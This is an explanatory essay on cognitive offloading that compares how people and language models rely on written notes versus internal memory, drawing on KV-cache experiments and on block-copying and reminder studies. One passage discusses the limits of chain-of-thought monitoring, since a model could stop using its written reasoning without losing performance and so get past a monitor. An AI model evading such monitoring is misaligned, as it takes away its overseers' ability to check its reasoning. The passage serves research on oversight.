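# When Agents Rely on Written Notes and When They Rely on Internal Memory

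## Internal memory, external notes and how to test which one is used

An agent, whether a person or a computer program, can keep information in internal memory or in external notes that it reads later. Suppose a woman writes a shopping list of twelve items, takes it to the shop and comes home with all twelve. She may have read the items off the list, or she may have learned them while writing it and never looked at it again. The fact that she had a list and bought everything on it doesn't show whether she relied on it.

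Writing the list is a case of cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines as using physical action to change what a task requires so that it demands less of the mind. Tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture also qualifies. What the woman remembers is her internal memory. The list is an external store, meaning anything outside an agent that holds information the agent can read back. Consulting or filling such a store has an access cost in time, effort or some penalty, but it can still take less time or effort than using the mind alone. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio from the computer game Tetris. Choosing a button and turning a falling shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 to turn it in the head.

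A list also changes the task. Drawing on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a shopping list turns a problem of recall (what did I need?) into one of recognition (is this the thing on the paper?) without expanding biological memory.

How much the woman still remembers depends on how she uses the list. Risko, Kelly, Lu and Pereira (2024) distinguish duplicative offloading, in which a person writes an item down and also tries to remember it, from substitutive offloading, in which she writes it down and makes little effort to remember it. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) compare duplicative offloading to backing up a file to the cloud while keeping a copy on the computer, and substitutive offloading to moving the file to the cloud, which frees space on the computer. The difference is one of degree. A shopper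 might learn the four awkward items and rely on the list for the other eight, and even someone who makes no effort to remember often retains the gist.

### Where a language model can keep information

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token should come next. Training gives it a large set of fixed numbers, its weights, which hold whatever it has learned about subjects such as chemistry or French. While it processes a text, it computes further numbers, its activations, layer by layer at every token. It stores some of these, the "keys" and "values", in the KV cache so that later tokens can draw on earlier ones without repeating the work. The model can also draw on the text in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once, which includes whatever it has written so far. A chain of thought is reasoning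 that the model writes before its answer, and a scratchpad is any text that it writes for its own later use. A model with suitable tools can also save a file and open it again days later.

Weights, activations and the KV cache are internal memory, and a file is an external store. Text in the context window is harder to classify.

The case for calling it external begins with how a model produces text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard under an odd constraint: every ten seconds your memory resets, and in each interval you may read the board and add a single word. If S_k is the token sequence after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append", then

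S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k).

Each step receives only S_k from the step before, and the weights stay fixed. On this account, the KV cache doesn't count as separate memory because it can be recomputed exactly from the tokens. This is why Levy and colleagues dislike the word "scratchpad". A person uses a scratchpad to supplement a memory that persists anyway, whereas a model has only the tokens to carry its progress from one step to the next. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, likewise describes the intermediate steps as external memory.

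A model reads its earlier words through its cached activations, not directly as a person reads a list. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine what the model computes next, which makes the cache an internal state in the control engineering sense. Describing the model's memory as the text or as the cache is equivalent as long as the cache is the one the text would produce, but the cache can differ. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) presents a method by which an AI agent modifies its cache without changing the text.

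Even an unmodified cache can store information, such as a number, that the text at the same position does not express. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed rows of meaningless dots between a question and the space for its answer. On small systems of equations, the dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large model with public weights, from 31% to 61%. They could decode intermediate values from the activations at the dots. They then copied the cached activations at those positions from one problem into a matching problem with a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, although the model gave that answer outright only 6% of the time. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues' point, since the question and the dots together still determine the cache.

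So written reasoning counts as an external store because an experimenter can read, delete or rewrite it, although the model may also be using what it computed while processing the text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's final-layer vector straight back in as the next input without choosing a word. That kind of reasoning is clearly internal. Models also need time and computing power to write, and developers can add a length penalty, which lowers the training reward as the written reasoning gets longer.

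### Removal, corruption and withdrawal

Watching a shopper succeed doesn't show whether the shopper used notes or memory, so an experimenter has to interfere with the notes and see what changes. This can be done in three ways, each suited to a different question.

The removal test makes the agent do the task without notes from the start. The shopper is told beforehand that she will have no paper, and a language model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. If performance falls, the notes supplied something the agent couldn't compensate for, but the test doesn't show what. Writing the list may have helped the shopper more by fixing the items in her memory than by giving her something to read. In a model, deleting the chain of thought also removes token positions where it might have done computation that doesn't appear in the text. Brauer and colleagues' dots suggest a control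 for this, which is to replace the words with filler and measure how much of the lost performance returns. If performance holds up, the agent can manage without notes, but it may still rely on them completely when it has them. A shopper who knows she will have no list can try harder to remember the items.

In the corruption test, the experimenter changes the content of the notes and lets the agent carry on. If someone changes "flour" to "flowers" on a shopping list and the shopper buys flowers, she relied on the list. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, ran this kind of test on people who had saved information in a digital store. Skulmowski (2023), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization*, reports that the participants rarely noticed the change and even took the altered information into their own memory.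 Such a result shows that the notes controlled behaviour at that moment, but not that the agent had no memory of its own. The shopper may have dimly remembered flour and trusted the list over herself. If an agent disregards an altered entry, it may be because it never consults its notes, or because the entry was absurd and it caught the error. Skulmowski also cites evidence that people become harder to mislead once they know about earlier tampering.

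*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how the corruption test can mislead when applied to language models. Li gave models a prompt with a rule (cancel an order only if its status is "pending") and a status field, then changed the status to "shipped", so that the right action changed from cancelling to refusing. When Li recomputed only the status field's cached activations, the models kept acting on the old status. Recomputing everything after the field fully restored the correct decision. This is because a model works out the conclusion when it first processes the prompt and stores it in the activations of later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, which it then uses to make its decision. The field's own cached activations accounted for less than 1% of the decision. When Li planted the opposite conclusion in those later activations, the models followed it even though it contradicted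 the prompt.

An experimenter who changed one cached word and recomputed nothing after it would therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignores its notes, when it had drawn on a conclusion stored later in the cache. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by having the model reprocess the text from the change onward. When Li let an eight-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it decided, refreshing only the field was enough because the model reread it, but the same edit had no effect without the reasoning. Li adds that the effect of refreshing only the field varies considerably between models.

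The withdrawal test takes notes away from an agent that expected to have them, to find out whether it also kept the information in its own memory. Its performance should be compared with that of an agent that knew from the outset it would have no notes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our shopper brings home twelve items with her list, eight when she knows in advance that she won't have one, and five when the list is unexpectedly taken away at the shop door. Having the list gains her four items, and counting on it loses her three when it is taken away. If she had offloaded duplicatively, putting as much effort into remembering as if she had no list, that loss would be close to zero.

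Even a clear gap of that kind has more than one explanation. Dupre and Ball, who withdrew reminders from people who had learned to trust them, warn that a drop in performance is "not uniquely diagnostic of substitution". The surprise itself may disrupt performance, or people may have planned to search their memory only when the reminder prompted them. For a language model, it is also unclear what "expected" could mean. Its weights are the same whether or not the notes later disappear, so any difference in what it retains must come from its training or from something in its context, such as an instruction stating that the file will be available next time.

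### Needing notes and following them

The removal test measures whether an agent needs its notes, and the corruption test measures whether it follows them. Either can be true without the other, as these invented cases show.

| | Altering the notes changes what the agent does | Altering the notes changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing without notes hurts performance | A caterer buys forty ingredients for a menu that someone else wrote. Without the list he forgets half of them. If a colleague changes "cumin" to "caraway", he buys caraway. | A student learns thirty names by writing them out and never looks at the sheet again. Without pen and paper she learns fifteen. If a friend swaps two names on the sheet, she recalls the names exactly as before. |
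| Doing without notes costs nothing | A man buys the same six things every Friday and could recite them, but he shops by reading his list. If his daughter changes "milk" to "oat milk", he buys oat milk. | A woman writes a list from habit and leaves it folded in her pocket. She fills the same basket with a list, without one, or with one that somebody has rewritten. |

Notes are load-bearing when removing or altering them changes what the agent does. The caterer, the student and the Friday shopper all have load-bearing notes, for different reasons.

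Brauer and colleagues' experiment with dots is a real example close to the student's case. The models did worse without filler, but they did about as well with counting sequences or the alphabet as with dots. The particular content therefore hardly mattered, although scrambled sequences helped less. Someone who ran only the removal test would find that such a model depends on the text, and might wrongly infer that the text records how the model got its answer.

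The Friday shopper illustrates a problem with supervising an AI system by reading its chain of thought. A model like him follows its notes but could stop using them and perform just as well. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and others that models have difficulty evading a monitor on tasks for which they need a chain of thought. That argument depends on the model needing its chain of thought, which a corruption test alone cannot establish.

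### Otto's notebook

Distinguishing internal memory from external notes assumes a boundary between the agent and the store, and the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue in a well-known paper that this boundary need not be the skin. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his memory and hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They point to four features of the case: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can get at it easily, he accepts what it says automatically, and he endorsed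 the entry when he wrote it (they are less sure that belief requires the last). Someone could take the notebook away, but they reply that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. The main objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, who argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that this reasoning commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy". A nerve acts on a muscle without being part of it, and a notebook can be closely tied to Otto's behaviour without being part of his memory. In their view, a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not derive from social convention. Clark has replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and the question remains in dispute.

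The three tests don't depend on which side is right, because both sides can agree about what Otto will do. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. This is a corruption test in the form of a thought experiment, and Adams and Aizawa can accept its result because it shows only the coupling they already grant. Clark and Chalmers also predict the result of a removal test when they say that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. If someone takes Otto's notebook while he is on his way to the museum, he will be lost, whether the notebook was a tool or part of his memory. Zhou and colleagues take a similar approach to AI agents. They keep Clark and Chalmers' idea that where one draws the boundary between agent and environment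 is a design choice that affects performance, but they take no position on what a mind is made of.

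## Copying coloured blocks: how the cost of looking changes what people memorize

Psychologists have often studied how the time and effort needed to consult an external store affect people's reliance on it by asking them to copy a pattern. In the usual version, a person sees an original made of eight coloured blocks and copies it in an empty workspace, using blocks from a separate supply. She can look back at the original as often as she likes, so the number of looks is a rough measure of how much she relies on it instead of internal memory. For each block, she needs to know the colour to pick up the right one and the position to put it in the right place.

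### Looking twice for a single block

In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) had people copy coloured blocks to see how much they would remember when free to choose. *Deictic codes* (Ballard and colleagues, 1997) reviews the experiments and gives timings. The only instruction was to work as quickly as possible. Someone who memorized two blocks at a time would need four looks at the original, but people sometimes looked as many as 18 times. Most often they looked once before picking up a block, apparently for its colour, and again before putting it down, apparently for its position.

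People took about 3 seconds to copy a block when they looked at the original twice, 2 to 2.5 seconds when they looked once, and 1.5 seconds when they already remembered the block's colour and position and didn't look at all. They could have remembered more. *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995) reports that people who studied a pattern and then copied it from memory managed up to four blocks with few errors. Yet when fourteen people copied real Duplo blocks with the original in view, they averaged 1.5 looks per block.

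Ballard and colleagues considered whether the extra looks might be idle glances while the hand caught up, or checks on an unreliable memory. When they made all the blocks the same colour, people could remember groups of blocks as shapes, and looks fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per block. People would have had as much time for idle glances in this version, so most of the extra looks were probably for information.

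They also ran a kind of corruption test on three people. While a person's eyes were moving back to the original, the computer sometimes changed the colour of a block she hadn't yet copied. If the block she was about to copy changed before she had picked up a match for it, she looked at the original for only about 50 milliseconds longer, which suggests that she had kept almost nothing about its colour from earlier looks. If the change came after she had picked up a match, she looked for about 129 milliseconds longer. She usually didn't notice the change, and instead found a neighbouring block of the colour she had picked up and copied its position. She was holding one colour in internal memory and relying on the display for nearly everything else.

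From such results came the minimum memory hypothesis, on which people prefer looking to remembering even when looking takes longer. Ballard and colleagues proposed that working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind during a task, is expensive to use compared with moving the eyes. One of their reasons comes from the difficulty of learning a procedure. Suppose that a person keeps track of M things at once, can apply any of V visual or manual routines to them, and needs s steps to finish. The cost of searching for a new procedure could then grow as

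(MV)^s.

In a four-step task, holding two things in mind instead of one would multiply the search by 2⁴, or 16. On this account, a person who gets by with little in mind will adapt more easily when the task changes. This might explain a bias against memory, but the copying data don't test it directly.

People looked less often when looking became harder. Ballard and colleagues moved the original and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that people had to turn their heads, and looks fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per block. Turning the head takes both more effort and more time, so this result doesn't show whether the effort or the time made people remember more.

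### Making the original slower to see

In 2006 Gray, Sims and colleagues, in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, objected to the timing comparison behind the minimum memory hypothesis. The 1.5-second moves came almost entirely at the end of a trial, for the last block or two. By then the person had looked at the original many times and might have learned some of it. If so, the 1.5 seconds don't include the time she spent memorizing the last blocks during her earlier looks.

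Pelz's results fit this objection. His participants looked two or more times for over 90% of first blocks but only 30% of eighth blocks. Moves with a single look before pickup are a somewhat fairer comparison, since one look can supply both colour and position. These moves still took a second less than moves with two looks. But people may have already remembered the position in those moves too, so it remains uncertain how much time memorizing takes.

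Gray and colleagues proposed instead that people choose whichever mixture of looking, moving and remembering takes the least time. This is the soft constraints hypothesis, and it applies to small steps lasting between a third of a second and three seconds. A hard constraint determines what a person can do, such as a window that won't open until she moves the mouse to it. A soft constraint makes one of the possible methods more likely, but she can override it through training or a deliberate decision. On this view, how much people rely on memory depends only on how long an item takes to store and recall, and how likely they are to forget it and have to look again, not on any effort to spare memory itself.

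To test this, they covered the original, the supply and the workspace with grey boxes on a computer screen, so that students could see only one at a time. They made the original slower to uncover in three ways, with 16 to 18 students in each condition. They excluded each student's first ten trials so that students had time to settle on a strategy. They focused mainly on the first look of each trial, when everyone still had eight blocks to place and had not yet learned any of the pattern.

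In the first experiment, students uncovered the original by pressing a key, by moving the mouse onto it, or by moving the mouse onto it and waiting a second. The first two methods differed by an estimated 46 milliseconds, and students behaved much the same with both. Adding the one-second wait to the mouse movement cut looks per trial from 6.4 to 4.1, lengthened the first look from 1.2 to 2.3 seconds, and raised the number of blocks placed correctly after that look from 1.9 to 2.9.

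In the second experiment students had to click a button in the middle of the covered original, and the button was 260, 60 or 8 pixels wide. Smaller targets take longer to hit. A standard measure of the difficulty is

ID = log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the target and W its width. As this index rose from 1.7 to 2.8 to 6.2, looks per trial fell from 5.1 to 4.2 to 3.5. Hitting a tiny button also takes care, so this experiment, like Ballard and colleagues' distant layout, changed time and effort together.

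The third experiment varied only the waiting time. Every student moved the mouse onto the original in the same way, then waited between 0 and 3,200 milliseconds.

| Delay before the original appears (ms) | Looks per trial | Length of first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.39 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.49 |
| 800 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.94 |
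| 1,600 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.11 |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.58 |

With the longest delay, a student who still looked 5.6 times would have waited about 18 seconds per pattern. The students looked 2.9 times instead, which cut the wait to about nine seconds.

These results rule out the idea that people always memorize as little as they can. But Gray and colleagues acknowledged that people might still have a milder bias, caring about time but treating a second of memorizing as worse than a second of looking. People would look less often as the delay grew with or without this bias, so the researchers needed to know how much the number of looks should fall if people considered only time.

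### A computer model that counts only seconds

They worked this out with a program called the Ideal Performer Model. Each time it uncovers the original, it chooses how many blocks to study, from one up to the number still to be placed. It has eight options with eight blocks left, seven with seven left, and so on, which makes 36 combinations of blocks left and blocks to study.

Every action takes the program a set time. It takes 185 milliseconds to shift attention to the original and 217 to move the mouse there, and then it waits out the delay. For each block it studies, the program spends 185 milliseconds shifting attention to the block, 50 forming a memory, and further time rehearsing that memory twice. It then fetches and places the blocks one at a time, recalling each from memory, until it has placed them all or fails to recall one. ACT-R, an established computer model of human cognition,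 determines how likely recall is to fail and how long it takes. Studying more blocks at once reduces the number of looks but risks wasting time on blocks that the program then forgets.

To find the fastest policy, Gray and colleagues used Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method in which a program tries different actions and learns what each one eventually costs. The only penalty was time, charged by the second much as a length penalty charges a language model for each token. For each situation s and choice a, the program learned

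Q(s, a) = −(seconds for this round + fewest seconds expected for the rest of the trial).

Gray and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 trials at each delay. They used it to calculate the best possible performance and didn't claim that people learn this way.

With delays of up to 400 milliseconds, the fastest policy begins by studying two blocks. The best number rises to three at 800 milliseconds, five at 1,600 and all eight at 3,200. But a poor first choice adds little time. With no delay, the worst option takes about 1.5 seconds longer than the best, in a trial of about 27 seconds.

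Since people don't always choose the fastest option, Gray and colleagues added some randomness. If U_k is the learned value of studying k blocks first, the model chooses k with probability

p(k) = e^(U_k/t) / Σ_j e^(U_j/t),

where the sum runs over all eight options and t sets the amount of randomness. As t approaches zero, the model always picks the fastest option. With the value that best matched the students, 0.491, it would pick the faster of two options 88.5% of the time if they differed by one second.

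The model matched the students closely. The researchers adjusted t and three memory settings to fit the average number of blocks placed after the first look, where the model accounted for 97% of the variation across the six delays (r² = 0.969). This fit alone is weak evidence, since four adjustable settings can easily match six steadily rising averages. The model's other predictions are stronger evidence. With the same settings, it also predicted the length of the first look (r² = 0.980), the number of looks per trial (r² = 0.970), and how often students placed each number of blocks (r² between 0.887 and 0.958, depending on the delay).

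So time alone can explain most of what the students did, but it is harder to rule out other influences, because Gray and colleagues had no competing model to compare. They knew of no version of the minimum memory hypothesis precise enough to program, and thought it unlikely that one would fit as well. A mild bias against memorizing could also go unnoticed. In the model, when there is no delay, studying one block first instead of two adds less than a tenth of a second to the whole trial, so a person who disliked memorizing could do less of it with little effect on her speed.

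### Programming a video recorder from memory

People who try to save time at each step may sometimes rely on an unreliable memory when a slower look would work better. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, tested this by having 72 students program a simulated video recorder. For each of four television shows, students entered the start time, end time, day and channel, and repeated the task until they got everything right twice in a row.

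One group could always see the details of the show in a window below the recorder. A second group saw grey boxes over the details and had to click a box to read the detail underneath. The third group also had grey boxes, but had to memorize the details and pass a test on them before each attempt.

Gray and Fu estimated how long it takes to use each source of information. Glancing at a visible detail takes about 500 milliseconds, and clicking on a box takes 1,000 to 1,500. Recalling a detail takes 500 to 1,000 milliseconds if it is half-learned and 100 to 300 if it is well learned. For a student with grey boxes who hasn't memorized the details, relying on a doubtful memory is therefore often faster than clicking.

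The students with grey boxes clicked sparingly, about 1.3 times per correct attempt, and mostly just before entering the relevant detail. They almost never clicked while entering it or straight afterwards, so they weren't checking their entries against the correct information. The group that had memorized the details clicked only 10 times in 205 correct attempts.

The two groups that hadn't memorized the details made more errors than the group that had been made to memorize them, and so needed more attempts. Gray and Fu were struck that every error was avoidable, because anyone in those two groups could have compared the settings with the correct details before finishing. Skipping this check saved them a little time, but the resulting errors kept them in the experiment longer overall.

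The evidence that harder access itself causes errors is weaker. As Gray and Fu predicted, the students with grey boxes did worst and those with visible details came in between, but the difference between these two groups wasn't statistically significant. Gray and colleagues later wrote that performance declined as access got harder, which is true of the two groups' averages but overstates what the experiment established. The evidence that harder access affects how often people look is clearer. Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight more students who could always see the details, and they looked about 4.3 times as often as the earlier group had clicked.

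### When the delay goes away

Patrick, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of training and experience on memory strategy*, used a block-copying task to test whether people who got used to a delay would go back to frequent looking once it ended, as they should if all that matters is how hard it is to look now. Two groups practised for 30 trials, one with a 2.5-second delay before the original appeared and one without a delay. A third group had no practice. All three then did ten trials without a delay.

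The Psychonomic Society's *The transcendental mind*, an article about the study for general readers, reports that during practice the group with the delay correctly placed an average of 3.45 blocks after the first look, compared with 2.15 for the group without it. After the delay was removed, the first group still averaged 2.86, compared with 2.14 for the second, so a little over half of the difference remained. The delay group made no more errors than the other group.

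Patrick and colleagues found that the strategy people used in practice didn't necessarily persist when looking had been easier in practice than in the later trials. They also found that meeting the delay on two consecutive looks within a single trial was enough to make people memorize more.

These results complicate the soft constraints hypothesis but don't contradict it, because Gray and colleagues had allowed that training could override the tendency to save time. The effect may also be brief. Gray and colleagues found that people took about ten trials to adjust to a new delay, and Patrick and colleagues' test lasted only ten trials. The 30 trials of memorizing may also have made people faster at it, so that memorizing more was a better use of their time than before.

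### Faster copying and poorer memory

People who look often and memorize little can copy quickly, but they may remember less afterwards. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied 20 arrangements of everyday objects on a tablet. Each arrangement had twelve pictures, too many for most people to hold in mind at once. For half of the students, the original took two seconds to appear each time they tried to open it. After two unrelated memory tasks, everyone had to rebuild all 20 arrangements from memory, which they hadn't expected.

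| Average per arrangement | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the original | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Copying time, leaving out the delays (seconds) | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Copying errors | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pictures later put back in the right place, out of 12 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The students without a delay copied faster and just as accurately, but remembered less. Within each group, those who opened the original more often also tended to remember less, but this may be because people with poor memories look more often. The difference between the groups is better evidence that frequent looking weakened memory, because Grinschgl and colleagues assigned students at random. The students with a delay might have used the wait to rehearse what they had seen, but in a statistical analysis, the change in how they copied accounted for most of their memory advantage.

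In a second experiment with eight pictures per arrangement, Grinschgl and colleagues told half of the students in advance about the memory test. Without a delay, the warning raised the average number of pictures students later put in the right place from 4.2 to 5.2. With a delay, it raised the average from 5.2 to 6.3. The warned students chose to open the original less often and study it for longer, as the delay had led other students to do.

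In a third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues separated frequent looking from the intention to remember. They forced some students to rely on the original as much as possible, and those who knew about the memory test could still make up for almost all of the harm this did to their memory. This is close to duplicative offloading, where people also keep the information in memory. When people don't expect to need the information later, frequent looking tends to be substitutive, taking the place of memorizing.

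Better memory can also help during the task itself. In three block-copying experiments, Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (*Improving Memory after Interruption*, 2009) compared an original that was always visible, one that people uncovered with the mouse, and one that appeared only after a further delay. People recalled the pattern better each time the original was made harder to access. Those who had faced the delay also found it easier to resume copying after an interruption, especially when interruptions came on half of the trials. The main disadvantage was that they took longer to finish.

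### Whether time is the only cost

A rough calculation from Grinschgl and colleagues' averages suggests that memorizing more because of a delay made students slightly slower overall. With the delays added back in, the delayed students in the first experiment took about 59.7 seconds per arrangement. If they had copied like the other group, opening the original 3.6 times and waiting two seconds each time, they would have taken about 56.6 seconds, or about three seconds less. The same calculation for the second experiment also gives a loss of about three seconds, both for students who knew about the memory test and for those who didn't.

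This comparison is only approximate because it uses averages from different people. But if the loss is real, it counts against the Ideal Performer Model, which minimizes the time for the whole trial. The broader soft constraints hypothesis can still explain the loss, because choices that save time at each step may add up to a slower trial. Alternatively, people may dislike waiting more than the lost seconds alone would justify.

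Physical effort may also matter apart from the time it takes. Luo and Franchak (2022) list the effort of turning the eyes, head and body among the influences on whether people look or remember, along with time limits, the consequences of errors and previous training. Gray and colleagues' third experiment shows that a delay changes behaviour even when the movement stays the same, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of physical effort. Other researchers have measured people's reluctance to make a mental effort by attaching payments to remembering and to using reminders.

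People who look often while copying don't necessarily rely more on external stores in general. Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, gave 65 students a copying task and a task in which they could set reminders for things they had to do later, and repeated both the next day. Within each task, students behaved consistently across the two days. But students who looked back more often when copying were no more likely than others to set reminders.

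## Setting reminders for points: reward, effort and confidence

The block-copying experiments show that people memorize more when looking takes longer. They leave open whether people also dislike the mental effort of remembering or misjudge how well they would remember. To separate these influences, researchers need to know each person's best choice so they can see how far she departs from it, and then try to change one possible cause at a time. Psychologists at University College London have done this with a task in which people earn points for remembering, but fewer if they use reminders.

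### Dragging circles in order

The original version of the task had no points. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, showed people ten numbered circles on a computer screen and asked them to drag the circles in order to the bottom edge, where each one disappeared. Before each trial he gave them one or three exceptions, such as dragging circle 3 to the top instead. People could keep the exception in mind until they reached that circle, or they could immediately move circle 3 close to the top edge so that its position would remind them what to do, like something left by the front door to take to work. The second strategy uses the screen as an external store and takes one extra mouse movement.

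Gilbert told people about this method and let them choose whether to use it. Half of the 100 participants were interrupted by an arithmetic question during each trial. People set more reminders for three exceptions than for one, and the interrupted group set more than the other group. The two groups were about equally accurate. To find out how interruptions affect unaided memory, Gilbert then tested another 100 people with each circle fixed in place until its turn, so that nobody could set a reminder. This time the interrupted group did worse. Apparently, the interrupted people in the first experiment had used reminders to make up for what they would otherwise have forgotten.

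Larger experiments, with 996 people in the analysis, measured how often people set reminders and how much the reminders helped. In an easier version of the task, people who could set reminders did so for about 33% of exceptions when there was one and 67% when there were three. In a harder version, where people had to spell out a word with another set of circles before they could begin, these figures rose to 75% and 90%. With three exceptions in the harder version, people who could set reminders got 89% right, and people who couldn't got 80%.

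To test whether remembering something for a few seconds is related to remembering things like appointments, Gilbert offered the same people three payments of 25 cents for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. All 996 had said they intended to collect all three payments, but 47% collected none. People who did better at dragging circles collected slightly more payments. The correlation was only 0.13, but two standard laboratory tests of memory for intentions predicted the payments less well.

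### The break-even value

People evidently set more reminders when they need them more, but they might still set too many or too few. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues added points to the task in *Optimal use of reminders* (2020). In this version, six circles are visible at a time, and when one leaves, a new one replaces it. Some new circles appear in blue, orange or pink for two seconds and then fade to yellow. The colour indicates which edge the person should drag the circle to when its turn comes. Ten of the 25 circles in a trial start in one of these colours, which is more than most people can remember unaided.

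Before some trials, the person chooses whether to rely on memory or set reminders. Each special circle she gets right earns 10 points if she relied on memory, or between 1 and 9 points, depending on the trial, if she set reminders. On other trials the computer assigns the method, which shows how accurate she is with each.

Let a be her accuracy from memory, r her accuracy with reminders, and v the points on offer for each item with reminders. She can expect 10a points per item from memory and vr points with reminders. The two are equal when vr = 10a, so the break-even value is

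v* = 10a / r.

If she remembers 55% of the special circles unaided and 100% with reminders, v* is 5.5. Her memory earns 5.5 points per item on average, so she should use it when the offer for using reminders is 5 points and set reminders when the offer is 6. Someone who remembers 80% unaided should use memory even when the offer is 6.

The researchers then fit a curve to her choices to estimate the value at which she actually switches between methods. Reminder bias is the break-even value minus this switching value. If her break-even value is 5.5 and she switches at 4.5, her bias is +1, and she will accept reminders for 5 points when memory would have earned more. A negative bias means she uses reminders too little.

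People in the 2020 experiments forgot about 45% of items unaided and about 5% with reminders. Even allowing for that benefit, they chose reminders more often than would have earned them the most points. Several later experiments found the same bias, and the original ones found that a person's bias stays fairly stable over time. The resulting loss can be small. Accepting 5 points when the break-even value is 5.5 loses about five points on a trial with ten special circles. The bias isn't necessarily irrational either, because the calculation counts only points, and a person might gladly give up five points to avoid keeping ten instructions in mind.

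A small extension of the equation shows why the bias is hard to explain from choices alone. Suppose that a person believes her unaided accuracy is b, which may differ from a, and that she dislikes remembering an item as much as she would dislike losing e points. She will then switch at

v = (10b − e) / r.

Suppose someone's true accuracy is 55% from memory and 100% with reminders. If she underestimates her memory at 45% and doesn't mind the effort of remembering, she switches to reminders at 4.5 points. She also switches at 4.5 if she judges her memory correctly but avoiding the effort is worth a point to her, so her choices would look the same in both cases. She might also set reminders out of habit, without comparing the options.

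### Lower confidence, more reminders

The most direct way to look for mistaken beliefs is to ask people how well they expect to remember. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people first dragged circles without reminders and rated their confidence, then repeated the task with reminders available. Those who had remembered less set more reminders, as they should. But among people who remembered equally well, the less confident also set more. Learning from experience which situations call for reminders wouldn't explain this difference, because people can do that without assessing their own memory.

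The experimenter had explained the reminder method to people in that experiment. In everyday life, people usually have to think of it themselves, and perhaps only confident and capable people do. Boldt and Gilbert explained the method to 188 people and left another 175 to discover it. To show that moving the circles was allowed, they told everyone a story about "charging" each circle by dragging it over a battery. People who had to discover the method set fewer reminders, but in both groups less confident people set more, whatever their actual ability.

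These are correlations, and something else about unconfident people might lead them to set reminders. In one of the 2020 experiments, Gilbert and colleagues changed people's confidence directly by giving some people easy practice trials and others hard ones, and by describing the same score either as excellent work or as leaving room for improvement. Easy practice and praise raised confidence without changing how much people remembered, and people used reminders less, which is good evidence that beliefs affect the choice.

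The same experiment shows that beliefs can't be the whole explanation. People who had both easy practice and praise became overconfident, yet they still used too many reminders. If only beliefs mattered, they should have used too few, because overestimating b raises the switching value above break-even.

### A model of asking for a hint

Confidence may also vary between items, as when a shopper is sure of remembering the milk but not the spice. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) studied this with word pairs in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*. In the first of four experiments, 27 people learned three lists of 40 pairs, half easy (related words) and half difficult (unrelated words). They could save up to 20 pairs from each list on a computer, and they tended to save the difficult ones.

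In the test, participants saw one word of a pair and had to supply the other. They gained 20 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. On half of the trials, they could give up 3 points for help. The computer then showed the first two letters of the answer if they had saved that pair, and nothing if they hadn't.

Hu and colleagues built a model of when people should ask. Let P be the chance of recalling a word unaided, and H the amount by which the person thinks a hint would raise that chance. The expected scores are

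without a hint: 20P − 20(1 − P) = 40P − 20

with a hint: 40(P + H) − 20 − 3.

The difference is 40H − 3, so a person should ask whenever H is greater than 3/40, or 0.075. P has dropped out of the comparison. Confidence therefore affects the decision only if people think that a hint helps more with some words than with others. Hu and colleagues wrote this as

H = β₀ + β₁P

and compared three versions, in which the expected benefit of a hint stays constant, rises with P or falls with P. The falling version accounted for people's behaviour. It makes sense, because a hint can add little to a word that one is almost certain to recall.

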